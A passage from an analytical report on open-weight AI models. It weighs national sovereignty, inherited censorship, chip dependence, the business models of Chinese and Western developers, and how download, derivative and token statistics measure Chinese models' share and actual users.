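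Even a rich state may prefer to build on a foreign model, as the United Arab Emirates shows. Abu Dhabi's government is spending $3.54 billion on a domestic cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to CNAS. Yet when a state-founded university and the technology company G42 built K2-Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, they started from Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, which let them concentrate on reasoning. The university later released K2-Horizon, so relying on a Chinese model for one project evidently did not stop it from developing the expertise to do so.

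### Whether one dependency replaces another

*Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Europe would still rely on foreign developers for improvements, and would have to find its own replacements for the safety tools and compliance software that closed developers provide.

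A government that builds on an open model still depends on the model's developer, but less than it would on a closed developer. If a closed developer cuts off a ministry, the ministry's service stops that day. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, SEA-LION would keep working, and Singapore would have time to choose another base. It could also reuse much of its own work, because the regional texts, practice questions and tests belong to the project. Moving from Llama and Gemma to Alibaba's Qwen took some effort but did not require starting again. AI Singapore has also made a version based on Apertus, which it chose because researchers can check exactly what went into it.

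This protection weakens over time, especially for work such as programming, where an old model soon falls behind. Chavez warned that the two most important suppliers might both become less open, since Meta had kept Muse Spark closed and Alibaba was signalling a similar change. Even if Meta keeps its promise to open Muse Spark, governments cannot compel either company to publish its next model. The Stanford memo therefore separates tasks for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models. Open weights offer far more independence for the first kind of task, but a government that also wants frontier models will probably still have to bargain with Washington or an American company.

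A foreign partnership gives less protection if the weights are not public. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary base. Its freedom to modify and reuse the model may depend on a contract, whereas Singapore can switch to another supplier's weights without asking Alibaba.

### Inherited censorship and bias

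A government that adopts a model may also adopt its maker's political limits. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Such limits could be a more practical problem in Southeast Asia, where China has territorial disputes with Vietnam and the Philippines in the South China Sea. SEA-LION serves speakers of both countries' languages, and a Filipino teacher who asks it about the dispute needs an answer that doesn't simply repeat Beijing's position.

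Further training doesn't necessarily remove such habits, because it mainly changes how a model handles the kinds of question in the new data. AI Singapore may have preserved them in SEA-LION v4.5, which it made by training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen to imitate a 397-billion-parameter Qwen on regional prompts. If the larger model gave a slanted answer, the smaller one would have learned to give it too. AI Singapore has published tests of translation, toxicity and cultural knowledge, among other things, but not of political censorship. It also warns that it has not aligned the model for safety and leaves that work to users, so a ministry would need to run its own checks before giving the model to the public.

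Open weights at least let others correct a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on censored subjects. A government could do the same for the subjects it cares about, if it knows what to look for. It might also want to correct American models, which have their own built-in assumptions.

Training a model at home replaces foreign influence with domestic choices. *Apertus*, from USI, a university in Ticino, describes how the Swiss team checks the model's answers against the principles of Swiss democracy and trains it to prefer suitable ones. Many citizens would welcome that, but a less democratic government could use the same power to build in its own censorship. Knowing the training data doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Swissinfo has reported biases in the model despite the project's openness.

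### Foreign chips

Almost every government that runs its own model runs it on foreign hardware. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. CNAS concludes that a national data centre "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". The Swiss project depended on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), calls the country fortunate to have bought them before the US government restricted exports.

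Installed chips, like downloaded weights, keep working if relations with the supplier worsen. But chips wear out, and a government can't copy them to serve more people. These limits matter less for smaller models. SEA-LION v4.5 needs 51 GB of graphics memory, so one H100 can run it for a small office, and a country could keep a few spares. A state that wanted to run Kimi K3 for its whole civil service would need a large and continuing supply of chips.

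Access to computing is also very uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Europe and Central Asia went from 3 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2018 to 44 in 2025, while other regions had far fewer. So a free model helps the poorest governments least in absolute terms, even though they are least able to train their own. Small models reduce this problem, and most of the national projects described here have at least one that fits on a single large chip.

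### Few known users, and many private builders

The case is weakest on evidence of actual use. By September 2026, Apertus had been downloaded more than 4 million times, yet the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments and just over 100 derivative versions. There are certainly others, but a download may be only an automated test. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a search tool for the city's residents and found that version 1.5 followed instructions better than its predecessor but still trailed commercial models in keeping to the available sources. Liip had not yet used it for any client.

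A project can be worthwhile even if it is little used. The Swiss model trains specialists as well as serving offices, and a government may want a fallback that it seldom needs. But a fallback only helps if it is ready to use. According to the Stanford memo, there is a wide gap between ambitious national strategies and the capacity to carry them out, and many projects lack clear funding and expertise. To spend the money well, a ministry needs to identify the service that would stop if its foreign supplier withdrew, then test the replacement on that service.

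Private firms do much of the development even when the state pays. South Korea's programme named five groups to build national models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage, according to Hugging Face (2026). SK Telecom led the work on A.X K1, bought its own Nvidia chips and received government grants of undisclosed size. It released the weights under a licence that lets any ministry or rival company use and modify them for free. The state gained a Korean model it can run without asking permission, and SK Telecom gained public funding, experience and a product to build on.

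The benefits are easier to separate in Ticino's translation service. Artificialy gets a customer for its commercial software, and the canton can translate migration files without sending them to an outside company. The canton could also hire another contractor to maintain the model. In Singapore, Alibaba gained a prominent government user but doesn't own the result. The public still benefits when these firms profit, but a government that depends on one particular contractor to adapt or run the model has gained less sovereignty than its project's name implies.

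## The case that model makers, chip sellers and their home states gain the most

A Swiss canton or a delivery company that runs a free model still has to pay for chips, a data centre and often a contractor. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the general argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They divided AI into models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and asked what openness changes in each. They found that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on an open model, but that openness alone leaves power in the industry as concentrated as before, because the same few firms still own the data centres and have the customers. The three had argued in 2023 that AI depends on costly resources "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

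The argument draws partly on the history of open-source software. Large firms have long used such software to set standards and benefit from unpaid work. Meta gave away PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, and it became the industry's usual choice. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that this had been valuable because the best outside developers now used the same tools as Meta's staff, so Meta could easily adopt what those developers invented. Open models can work the same way. When an independent programmer adapted Moonshot's software for older chips, Moonshot got a wider market for Kimi K3 without paying for the work.

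When Widder, Whittaker and West were writing, Meta was the best-known maker of open models. Many of the leading makers are now start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have invested in two of them, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the rise of start-ups may be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that openness only helps giants.

### How a free model earns money

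Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study for Stanford University, describe the basic method as indirect. A developer gives away a model, many people try it, and the developer directs some of them to paid products.

The simplest such product is access to the same model on the developer's own computers. Most people who want to use a 2.8-trillion-parameter model can't run it themselves, and its maker is an obvious place to buy access. The maker can also start selling before anyone else has the weights. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before releasing them. Alibaba did something similar with Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Alibaba charged overseas users $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, and promised the weights for the following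 week.

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose from $300 million in June 2026 to $1 billion by October, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. More than 70 per cent of the June revenue came from developers who paid to send requests to Moonshot's models, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. K3 came out between the two dates and probably explains much of the growth, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the free weights, because a closed K3 of the same quality might also have sold well.

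In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned about 85 per cent of its revenue from custom work, installing models on customers' own machines. A year later the share was 13.5 per cent, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Revenue from custom work had fallen by a fifth, to about $19 million, while sales of access to hosted models had risen from about $4 million to about $123 million. Custom work needs engineers for each client, whereas a hosted service can serve thousands of programmers at once if it has enough chips.

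Other hosts can sell access to a developer's open weights, so the developer may try to collect a share of their income. Moonshot does this through K3's licence. Z.ai is considering revenue-sharing deals with foreign cloud companies that would host its open models, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*.

A developer can also give away some models and charge for better ones. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), but promised to release smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The small models still bring in developers, who may later pay for the large one. France's Mistral has long done both. In 2025 it published its smaller models but kept Mistral Medium 3 for paying customers,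 some of whom had it installed on their own servers. Mistral is private and doesn't publish quarterly results. Much of its money has come from investors, including €1.3 billion in 2025 from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

Cloud companies can earn money from open models even when they didn't make them. Alibaba sells cloud services and also makes its own open models, called Qwen. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that stronger models make the company's other cloud services more attractive to customers, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. A customer that comes for Qwen may also rent storage, databases and computing power, some of which runs on chips that Alibaba designed.

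Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) reports that Alibaba's revenue from cloud and computing rose 53 per cent to $9.1 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and that the division's adjusted operating profit more than doubled to about $1.3 billion. AI products brought in $2.7 billion. But the division with Alibaba's AI laboratories and its Qwen app lost about $1.6 billion, so the two divisions together lost roughly $250 million. Capital spending rose 60 per cent to about $7.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Alibaba doesn't disclose how much each model earns, so outsiders can't tell whether giving Qwen away has paid for itself.

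Nvidia is better placed because it sells chips to people who run any kind of model. If a bank rents the $560,000-a-year cluster described earlier to run K3 for its own staff, Moonshot gets nothing, but the cloud company collects rent and Nvidia has already sold the chips. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $115 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual report. Open models account for only part of that, since the figure includes chips for closed models, and OpenAI and its peers were among the largest users.

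Free models can also help a company by pushing down its rivals' prices. A firm that earns its money from chips, cloud services or advertising has little to lose if models become cheap, and its customers then have more to spend on everything else. A firm that sells only closed models has to compete with the price of hosting an open one. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that widespread open models could turn AI into something like a commodity and squeeze the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic. There was little sign of lost sales by the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion, though Anthropic might have grown faster or charged more without open competitors.

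### Nvidia's alliance and its members

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, three days after it and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. The alliance says it aims to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Nvidia cites the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that defenders need models they can run themselves. It asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against blanket restrictions.

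At the launch Axios reported more than 25 founding members, and Nvidia's list had grown to about 120 by late October. Many of them sell the hardware or computing power needed to run open models. Dell, HPE and Lenovo make servers, Intel and Samsung make chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing. Security companies such as CrowdStrike can build products on models that they are free to modify. HPE is a user as well as a supplier, and its announcement emphasises that it uses open-weight models to make its software more secure (HPE, 2026). *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), from the Linux Foundation, whose whole business is open-source software, places the alliance in the open-source tradition.

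Anthropic and OpenAI are missing from the list. Axios concludes that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights, and the membership mostly fits. But DoorDash, Uber, Visa and Capital One also joined, and they are mainly buyers of AI. They have their own reason to want open models, which lower their bills and give them a choice of supplier. Because Nvidia and its customers share an interest in open weights, the alliance's support for them is weak evidence about who gains most, though that doesn't make the security argument wrong.

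Nvidia also pays to develop open models. In March 2026 it formed the Nemotron Coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral, Cursor and Reflection, to build an open model on Nvidia's cloud, DevStyler reports. The members get computing power and expertise, while Nvidia gets a strong American-led model for its Nemotron family and a group of developers used to its hardware. Nvidia can afford to give the model away as long as people run it on Nvidia chips.

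### The two feedback loops

The case that home states gain the most is mainly about China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China's open releases set off two processes that strengthen each other. Luong wrote the paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

In the first loop, adoption leads to improvement. A Chinese laboratory publishes a model, other developers adapt it and publish their own versions, and the next generation of models builds on whatever worked. The better models attract more developers. DeepSeek, for example, trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on the outputs of its own R1 model, and reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, turned a small Qwen model into a popular tool for captioning videos. Neither company had to pay for Qwen's original training. New companies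 also become known through widely used free models, which helps them hire engineers and raise money.

In the second loop, cheap models let more factories, warehouses and robot makers use AI. Their cameras and machines produce records that nobody could collect from the internet. Developers can use these records to train better specialised models, which more factories will want. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong that inspected its products using AI with high-definition cameras, cutting equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saving more than $140,000 a year.

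Small models connect the two loops. A model that spots faults on a production line doesn't need Kimi K3's size or the most advanced chips, so American export controls do little to hinder it. Luong warns Congress that the controls target the training of large models, while China may be gaining an advantage that depends on its manufacturing base.

The first loop clearly exists, but its benefits cross borders. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2 on China's Kimi K2.5, and South Korea's A.X K1 uses a technique from DeepSeek. Meta's experience is a warning to any government that expects its own country to collect the gains. Luong reports that Meta moved away from open releases partly because Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek in particular, had used Llama to catch up. Some of the benefit of an American model therefore went to the United States' main competitor.

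The evidence for the second loop is weaker. The Guangdong factory saved money, but the example doesn't show that its data reached a model developer or improved anyone else's model. A manufacturer has good reasons to keep such records from competitors. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". A German or Korean factory can also download Qwen and learn from its own production line. China has far more factories, which could give it a lead over time. That lead would come more from its industry than from publishing models abroad, since Chinese factories could use Qwen just as well if Alibaba released it only at home.

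### How far Beijing directs the releases

The Chinese government has long supported open-source technology. Its 2017 plan for AI promoted open platforms, and the "AI+" initiative of August 2025 made widespread adoption the main aim of its AI policy. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, though data centres in these regions were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Luong also reports that governments subsidise the use of models, and that Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI.

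Meinhardt and colleagues think state support has mattered but doesn't amount to direction. They say the state has mostly educated engineers, funded research and helped build computing infrastructure, and has seldom subsidised open-weight developers directly. DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund, seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help. China's premier invited its founder to a high-level meeting only after its V3 model had become famous. The $8 billion investment fund mentioned earlier suggests a larger role for state money, but it is hard to know how much larger without amounts for each firm.

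Commercial pressure explains several of the companies' decisions better than state orders do. The head of Baidu, a Chinese search company, was one of the country's leading advocates of closed models until competitors' free ones became popular, and Baidu opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are China's most widely used open family, made its flagship Qwen4-Max closed, although official policy still favoured openness. That would be an odd choice if Beijing were deciding on each release.

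The Chinese government can still gain from releases it didn't order. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for shared development and "equal rights to develop and use AI", and Chinese diplomats contrast this with American export controls. Free models from private companies make the plan's offer to share AI more credible, at little cost to the state.

Beijing also has power over the companies and could use it to stop the next release. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that Beijing restricted travel by some DeepSeek executives. In 2026, regulators reportedly opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot. Moonshot gave up its offshore structure and moved its legal seat to mainland China before applying to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to *Moonshot-Aktie in Sicht* (2026).

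### Does adoption bring influence over standards?

Luong argues that if developers everywhere start from Chinese models, China could shape the design, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders. She points to a long effort to promote Chinese alternatives to Western technology, including Red Flag Linux in the early 2000s, Huawei's OpenHarmony operating system and Alibaba's model hub, ModelScope. In September 2025 China's internet regulator published a framework for AI standards, with particular emphasis on open-source models.

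The best evidence so far is technical. DeepSeek popularized large open models divided into many experts, a method that it didn't invent and that leading developers now use routinely. This earns Chinese engineers respect and probably helps them recruit. But a Korean company can use a published technique without owing China anything, and Beijing can't withdraw it.

In other respects Chinese developers follow foreign standards. They publish on Hugging Face, an American company's hub. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both American. Most foreign users run the models on Nvidia chips, often with vLLM, software that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Washington can restrict exports of the chips, which gives it some influence over how people abroad use Chinese models. Luong presents the danger mainly as a possibility and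 gives no example of an international standard that China won because people were using its models.

Influence is more likely where a Chinese company supplies the whole system. Huawei sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries. A customer there depends on Huawei for servers, maintenance and security, much as it would with a closed model, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that the customer's data may come under the control of a Chinese company. If China gains political influence through AI, it will probably come more from contracts like these than from downloads, because Alibaba has much less leverage over a ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines.

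### Small revenues, easy switching and falling prices

The most obvious objection to the supplier case is that open-weight developers don't earn much. At the end of August 2026 Z.ai's annualised revenue was $1.6 billion, and MiniMax had reported $800 million. With Moonshot's $1 billion in October, the three total $3.4 billion, about a twentieth of Anthropic's figure for July. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of how hard it is for Chinese start-ups to make money even as their models spread worldwide. Z.ai lost about $308 million in the first half of the year, and its revenue was about 30 per cent below analysts' forecasts, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026).

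But these firms are growing fast. Z.ai's sales in August alone were about $133 million, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Their investors have also done well on paper. Moonshot's latest funding round valued it at about $50 billion, or 50 times its annualised revenue, so Alibaba and Tencent may gain more from their stakes in Moonshot than it has yet earned from its customers. Those gains could disappear if growth slows.

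Users can also change models easily. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its spending on AI by steering staff towards cheaper models such as Kimi and GLM, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*. The switch helped Moonshot and Z.ai, which make Kimi and GLM, but Coinbase could leave them just as easily when something cheaper appears. DoorDash, too, could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. This makes it hard for a developer to turn popularity into lasting profit.

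A company can usually change models without changing chips. If it moves from Moonshot's Kimi to Z.ai's GLM, it can keep its Nvidia servers and its cloud contract. Moving to another maker's chips means testing everything again, and mistakes can be hard to spot, as with the settings that can corrupt K3's answers on AMD hardware. Easy switching between models is therefore a much bigger problem for Moonshot and Z.ai than for Nvidia.

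Competition passes much of the benefit on to buyers. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, it charged $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than it had charged overseas users for Qwen3.8-Max three months before. The weights were closed, so no other host could offer the model for less, but customers could still switch to Kimi or GLM. Alibaba also reported that the average cost per task in its own test of office work had fallen from $4.43 to $1.67.

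Z.ai's accounts roughly show who gets the money that buyers still spend. In the first half of 2026, direct costs took about 75 cents of every dollar that customers paid for its hosted models. Most of that presumably went on computing, since Z.ai complains of scarce capacity and the high cost of running models. The rest fell far short of covering its research spending, which was more than twice its total revenue. As long as demand for computing exceeds supply, the firms that make chips or rent them out can keep their prices up while model makers cut theirs. Nvidia may have to share more of this income with Chinese rivals. Z.ai tested its GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese-made chips, and Alibaba had shipped 470,000 of its own chips by February 2026, most of them for outside customers of its cloud.

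## What download and usage data reveal about who the users are

Nobody keeps a register of who runs open-weight models, so researchers count downloads from Hugging Face, derivative models uploaded there, and tokens that the marketplace OpenRouter forwards to hosts. These counts are good evidence of whose models are popular, and they support the view that Chinese makers have gained influence. But they are much weaker evidence of whether companies or governments use the models more.

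### How researchers count downloads

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had the best access to data because several of them work at Hugging Face and could use its internal logs. They analysed weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting only one download per user per day so that programs fetching the same files every few minutes would not distort the totals. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models. These accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 per cent of the total.

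Automated downloads made old models seem more popular than they were. vLLM's automated tests, for example, fetched a small model called OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses for anything else. For many comparisons, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This filter removes a lot of automatic traffic, but it also discards real demand for older models. If a public agency took 18 months to approve a model, its downloads would not be counted.

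Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, use a narrower sample and a cruder count. They track about 1,500 language models from leading makers, excluding image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers so software can search it. They count every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a model 50 times in a day adds 50 downloads. They removed abnormal spikes from the data for the period before July 2025. By March 2026 they had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Chinese models had taken the lead in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama.

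Download totals depend heavily on the counting method. Hugging Face published another analysis of its hub in August 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), people and programs downloaded one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of that year. That is about 70 per cent of the total that Longpre and colleagues found for 851,000 models over five years. Most of those 1.55 billion downloads presumably came from software that reloads the model whenever it starts.

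Kimi K2.5 is a clearer case of downloads far exceeding users, because so few people have the hardware to run it. Lambert and Brand list 11.7 million downloads by 23 May 2026. The model is about the same size as Kimi K2.6, which needs some 640 GB of memory, or eight H100 chips. If each download were a separate working copy, running them all would take about 94 million H100s, far more than Nvidia can have sold. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that Hugging Face logs requests for certain files belonging to each model, and that one user or automated tool can generate several. Download counts therefore indicate activity, not how many customers a model has.

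### Why China has 17 per cent in one count and 41 in another

News reports have given very different figures for China's share of open models. Most of the differences come from what each source includes.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of all kinds of model under a year old, one per user per day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
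| The same data, recalculated | As above, but only models whose makers have a home country | August 2024 to August 2025 | About 40% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Downloads, apparently of language models | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Every file request for about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 56% |
| Lambert and Brand, from OpenRouter | Tokens handled by the ten most-used open models | January 2026 | 72.7% |

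The Chinese share of downloads, 17.1 per cent, is low because Longpre and colleagues could not assign most downloads to any country. Models made by individual users accounted for 33.8 per cent of downloads, and those made by online groups with no national base accounted for another 23.8 per cent. American organisations' models accounted for 15.8 per cent. Among the 42.4 per cent of downloads that were of models from organisations with a known home country, the Chinese share was about 40 per cent and the American share about 37 per cent.

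These recalculated shares are very close to Hugging Face's March 2026 figures, which daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives as 41 per cent for China and 36.5 per cent for the United States. Hugging Face did not state what the 41 per cent was a share of, but it probably left out makers with no clear national base. Otherwise the two countries would account for 77.5 per cent of downloads, yet the same analysis attributes about half of all downloads over four years to such makers. The close match does not prove this, because the two periods overlap by only about six months, and DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* describes the Hugging Face figures as covering only large language models, which are a minority of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied.

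Lambert and Brand's figure is higher still because they track the main language models from well-known laboratories, where Chinese firms are strongest. But it is cumulative, so it includes the period when Llama and Mistral led. For the year to March 2026 alone, their totals imply a Chinese share of about 62 per cent.

Download counts also differ depending on who gets credit for altered copies. If a volunteer compresses one of Alibaba's Qwen models and uploads the result, a researcher can credit the downloads to the volunteer or to Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues use both methods. In the ranking that gives China 17.1 per cent, the most popular uploader is lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent of downloads. This account repackages other developers' models to run easily on personal computers. Many of its downloads are presumably of Chinese models, so crediting the original developers would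 raise China's share.

### Counting derivatives

The number of derivative models is in some ways a better measure of influence than downloads, because publishing one takes some work. The counts for Qwen are also consistent with each other. Hugging Face found more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026. Constellation Research quotes its August figure of 151,448 and a growth rate of 180 to 210 a day. At that rate the total would have passed 170,000 by the end of November, and 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) reports that it did.

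Larger figures for Qwen are harder to explain. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba counted more than 300,000 derivatives in August. Hugging Face had found over 200,000 in March when it included every model tagged with the name Qwen, so Alibaba may have used a similarly broad definition or added models from other hubs. Rai also reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Six months at that pace would total less than a billion. The 3 billion figure is best treated as a company's claim, because it comes without a published method.

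Counts of derivatives are also a poor measure of how organisations adapt models for their own use. Lambert and Brand find that 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, up from 10 per cent in November 2023, but they count only adaptations published on Hugging Face. Their count would leave out Airbnb's customised Qwen unless Airbnb uploaded it, and it would leave out an assistant that a defence ministry trained on secret documents. Most published derivatives come from enthusiasts and specialist firms. According to The AI Wire, Alibaba's own team published only 54 of the 28,531 versions of Qwen in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers.

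### Concentration among model makers

Economists often measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. If three firms have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. It would be 0.33 if they had equal shares, and 0.66 if they had 80, 10 and 10 per cent. A monopoly has an index of 1. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

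Longpre and colleagues calculated the index for both developers and countries. In 2021 the values were around 0.3 and 0.6. The higher one was presumably for countries, since American organisations had more than 60 per cent of downloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent. Concentration then fell sharply. After Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion in 2022, thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own image styles and variants. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

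The market was still far from a monopoly. In the year to August 2025, the ten most popular developers together had 53.4 per cent of downloads. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of all developers' shares, would be 1 in a monopoly. The top ten contributed 0.046, and the smaller developers could add at most about 0.01. Even if every download from lmstudio-community were credited to Alibaba, the index would be only about 0.07.

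But the same calculation gives a very different result with Lambert and Brand's figures. Qwen has about 46 per cent of their 2.04 billion downloads and Llama about 23 per cent, so the index is at least 0.27. Lambert and Brand count mainline language models, whereas Longpre and colleagues also include small search tools, image styles and repackaged copies. A ministry choosing a model for a national chatbot faces a market closer to Lambert and Brand's, with a few serious suppliers, one of which is much more popular than the rest.

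The index measures how concentrated downloads are among suppliers, not among users. Alibaba could have half of all downloads whether its models served a million small firms or three governments. The index is therefore useful for judging the claim that suppliers gain influence, but it doesn't show whether companies or states use their models.

### What token counts add

Token counts reflect actual use more closely than downloads do, because each token is a piece of text that a model has processed. They also give a different ranking. DeepSeek had 128 million cumulative downloads in January 2026, a small fraction of Qwen's total, but it had the largest share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, at 31 per cent. Few people can run DeepSeek's biggest models themselves, so many of its users pay a host to run them, and their requests pass through marketplaces without adding downloads.

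OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for the ten most-used open models each month. The Chinese share of the tokens those models processed rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025, so Chinese models had roughly 24 per cent of the total. OpenRouter itself had just under 1 per cent of the market in Nagle and Yue's study, but journalists sometimes treat such figures as global. Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?* cites OpenRouter's data for the claim that Chinese models make up nearly 30 per cent of global AI use, which is roughly their share on OpenRouter alone.

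Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has added to the confusion because it is cited for two different usage shares. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites it as finding that open models have 20 per cent of usage and 4 per cent of revenue. NeuronFeed cites it as finding that open models now handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter and that the seven most-used models there are all open. The 20 and 4 per cent are almost identical to what Nagle and Yue found for mid-2025 and probably come from their work. The majority share is a 2026 figure, in line with the 60 per cent that Uren gave for American requests, and reflects the shift towards open models since mid-2025.

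Part of that shift may be peculiar to OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because it has a limited range of customers and is skewed towards models that people can't easily buy elsewhere. Shares can also change quickly. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025, and by January the model had 27 per cent of the tokens among the top ten open models. A low price or one popular application could cause such a jump. On Vercel, a platform that companies use to build websites and applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests by June 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *中國開源模型超車美國 全球下載占比41%、熱門前六全包*.

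### An army and an automated test

All these sources identify a model's maker far better than its users. Longpre and colleagues looked up the home country of each organisation that had published a model, but published nothing about who downloaded it. When Hugging Face reports that 41 per cent of downloads are Chinese, it means that Chinese developers made the models, and the people who downloaded them could be in any country.

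Suppose an army downloads a model once, carries it to an air-gapped network and gives 100,000 staff access. If each person asks it 20 questions a day for 250 working days, the model answers 500 million questions in a year. A small software company has an automated test that downloads the same model every morning, asks it one question to check that the connection works, and deletes it, for a total of 365 downloads and 365 questions a year.

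Suppose an army downloads a model once, while a company runs a daily test that downloads it each time. After a year, the statistics would show one download for the army and 365 for the company. If the company ran its test every hour, Lambert and Brand's method would give 8,760 downloads, though Longpre and colleagues would still count 365. OpenRouter would record no tokens for either, because both run the model themselves. The army would continue using the model in its second year, but its download count would not change.

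The example is invented and is not evidence that armies use open models heavily. An army that downloaded the model and abandoned it after a week would leave the same trace. The counts can also miss use by companies. Lambert and Brand point out that a large deployment may need only one download, and that cloud companies can serve thousands of customers from their own copies. The error is probably largest for organisations that isolate their networks, which militaries do more than most companies.

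Download data can also miss public bodies that get their models through contractors. Artificialy fine-tuned the translation model for the canton of Ticino, and EdgeRunner AI adapted an OpenAI model for soldiers. If either firm downloaded the weights itself, even a perfect list of downloaders would show the firm, not the public body using the model.

### What is known about the users themselves

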